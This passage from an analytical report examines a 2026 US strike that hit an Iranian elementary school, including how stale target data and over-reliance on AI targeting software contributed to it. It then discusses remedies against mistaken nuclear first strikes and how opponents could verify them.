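On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. In April, an Iranian prosecutor had put the total at 156.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. Public information comes mainly from officials who spoke to journalists and from a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council. According to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a September Associated Press report in Gulf News, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The White House and State Department rejected the mission's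 report. If the mission is right, the missile hit what its operators aimed at, and the failure was in the choice of target.

The building had once been part of a military compound. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that satellite images show it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and later had public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. According to people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labeled the building a military target when Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received the coding.

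The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems did not communicate with each other. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers who had only outdated information, and did not compare old and new images, would have had little reason to doubt the target.

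Accounts of the software's role differ. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the target-development platform contained such alerts.

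In September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased Pentagon inquiry into a strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays that investigators found too much reliance on AI, along with old intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. The headline mentions only AI, so it overstates the findings. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent information, but it did not. Palantir, which makes the system, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

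The CNN and Bloomberg accounts may both be true if the alerts concerned old intelligence in general and nothing flagged this site. But they suggest different remedies. If officials dismissed a warning, better software would have made little difference. If they assumed the software was checking something it was not, they made a similar error to the students who stopped watching their gauges.

The school's wrong label seems to have come from an old database entry, and no public evidence shows that image-recognition software mistook the school for a military building. The Decoder also cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that the school was one of them. The best-supported account is that the software let staff process targets much faster and that some of them trusted it to catch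 errors.

Even that role is hard to separate from other changes. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had cut the Central Command team responsible for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. This shows such a check was feasible, but not that its absence caused the strike.

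A counterforce target list could contain the same kind of error. Its entries for silos, garrisons and command posts also come from databases that analysts build over decades, and a base that once held conventional missiles may now hold nuclear ones. Others in the government may have the correct information, but it may not reach the person who approves the list.

### Remedies and how an opponent could check them

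Proposed remedies address different errors, and most of them are difficult for the other side to verify.

| Remedy | Error it would reduce | Could an opponent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Undiscovered weaknesses in the software | No |
| Stated confidence limits | Leaders who take an estimate for a fact | No |
| Human control of launch decisions | A machine that starts an attack by itself | Barely |
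| Declaring which missile types are nuclear | Confusion between nuclear and conventional weapons | Partly, by watching deployments |
| Keeping drones and cyber operations away from nuclear forces | Monitoring that looks like an attack | Often for drones, rarely for cyber operations |

In adversarial testing, the attacker's own engineers try to deceive the software. This would reduce overconfidence most if the testers reported directly to the leader and did not depend on the program's success. Governments would normally keep the results secret, although publishing a failure would reassure the opponent and restrain the software's owner.

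With confidence limits, analysts could tell the leader the lowest success rate that the evidence allows and the conditions under which it might fall further. In the tunnel example, they would say that they had found 77 launchers and could not rule out another 20 or more underground. Reporting these limits takes few resources, and a government benefits from it even if its opponent does nothing similar. If the leader wants to know the limits, this is probably the most useful of these remedies for preventing an attack by mistake.

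Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that no one will check the results of operations involving AI. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article by Brian Hudson, calls for a required pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could expose bad data before the next conventional strike. The lessons for a nuclear first strike would have to come beforehand, from conventional wars and exercises.

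Official commitments focus on human control over nuclear launch. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law passed the next month states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A president who personally approved a strike based on a badly mistaken target list would still comply with both commitments.

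For weapons that could be either nuclear or conventional, Acton suggests that the United States, China and Russia declare how each type of missile and aircraft is armed, and agree not to acquire intercontinental missiles whose warheads are ambiguous. Military planners should also assume that each side may misidentify the other's weapons. Acton thinks states are highly unlikely to give up the ambiguous weapons they already have. Some may also value the ambiguity, because an attacker has to treat every such launcher as possibly nuclear.

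Limits on surveillance would address the threatened state's fear more directly. Governments could agree to keep drones a certain distance from missile garrisons, or to leave submarines alone in some patrol areas. An opponent can often see whether a drone has come too close, but it cannot see how software processes satellite images. Software has nothing visible to count, and its owner can copy or replace it in minutes. If inspectors asked to test it, the owner could hand over a weaker version, and a test on real launcher images would reveal both sides' vulnerabilities. Limits on the number and orbits of radar satellites would be easier to check than limits on software.

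Such limits would conflict with arms control. The SALT I agreement of 1972 and New START barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites and from hiding weapons in ways that prevented counting. Since New START expired, no treaty has stopped Russia or the United States from concealing more of its launchers. More concealment would make a disarming strike harder but leave each side less sure how many weapons the other has.
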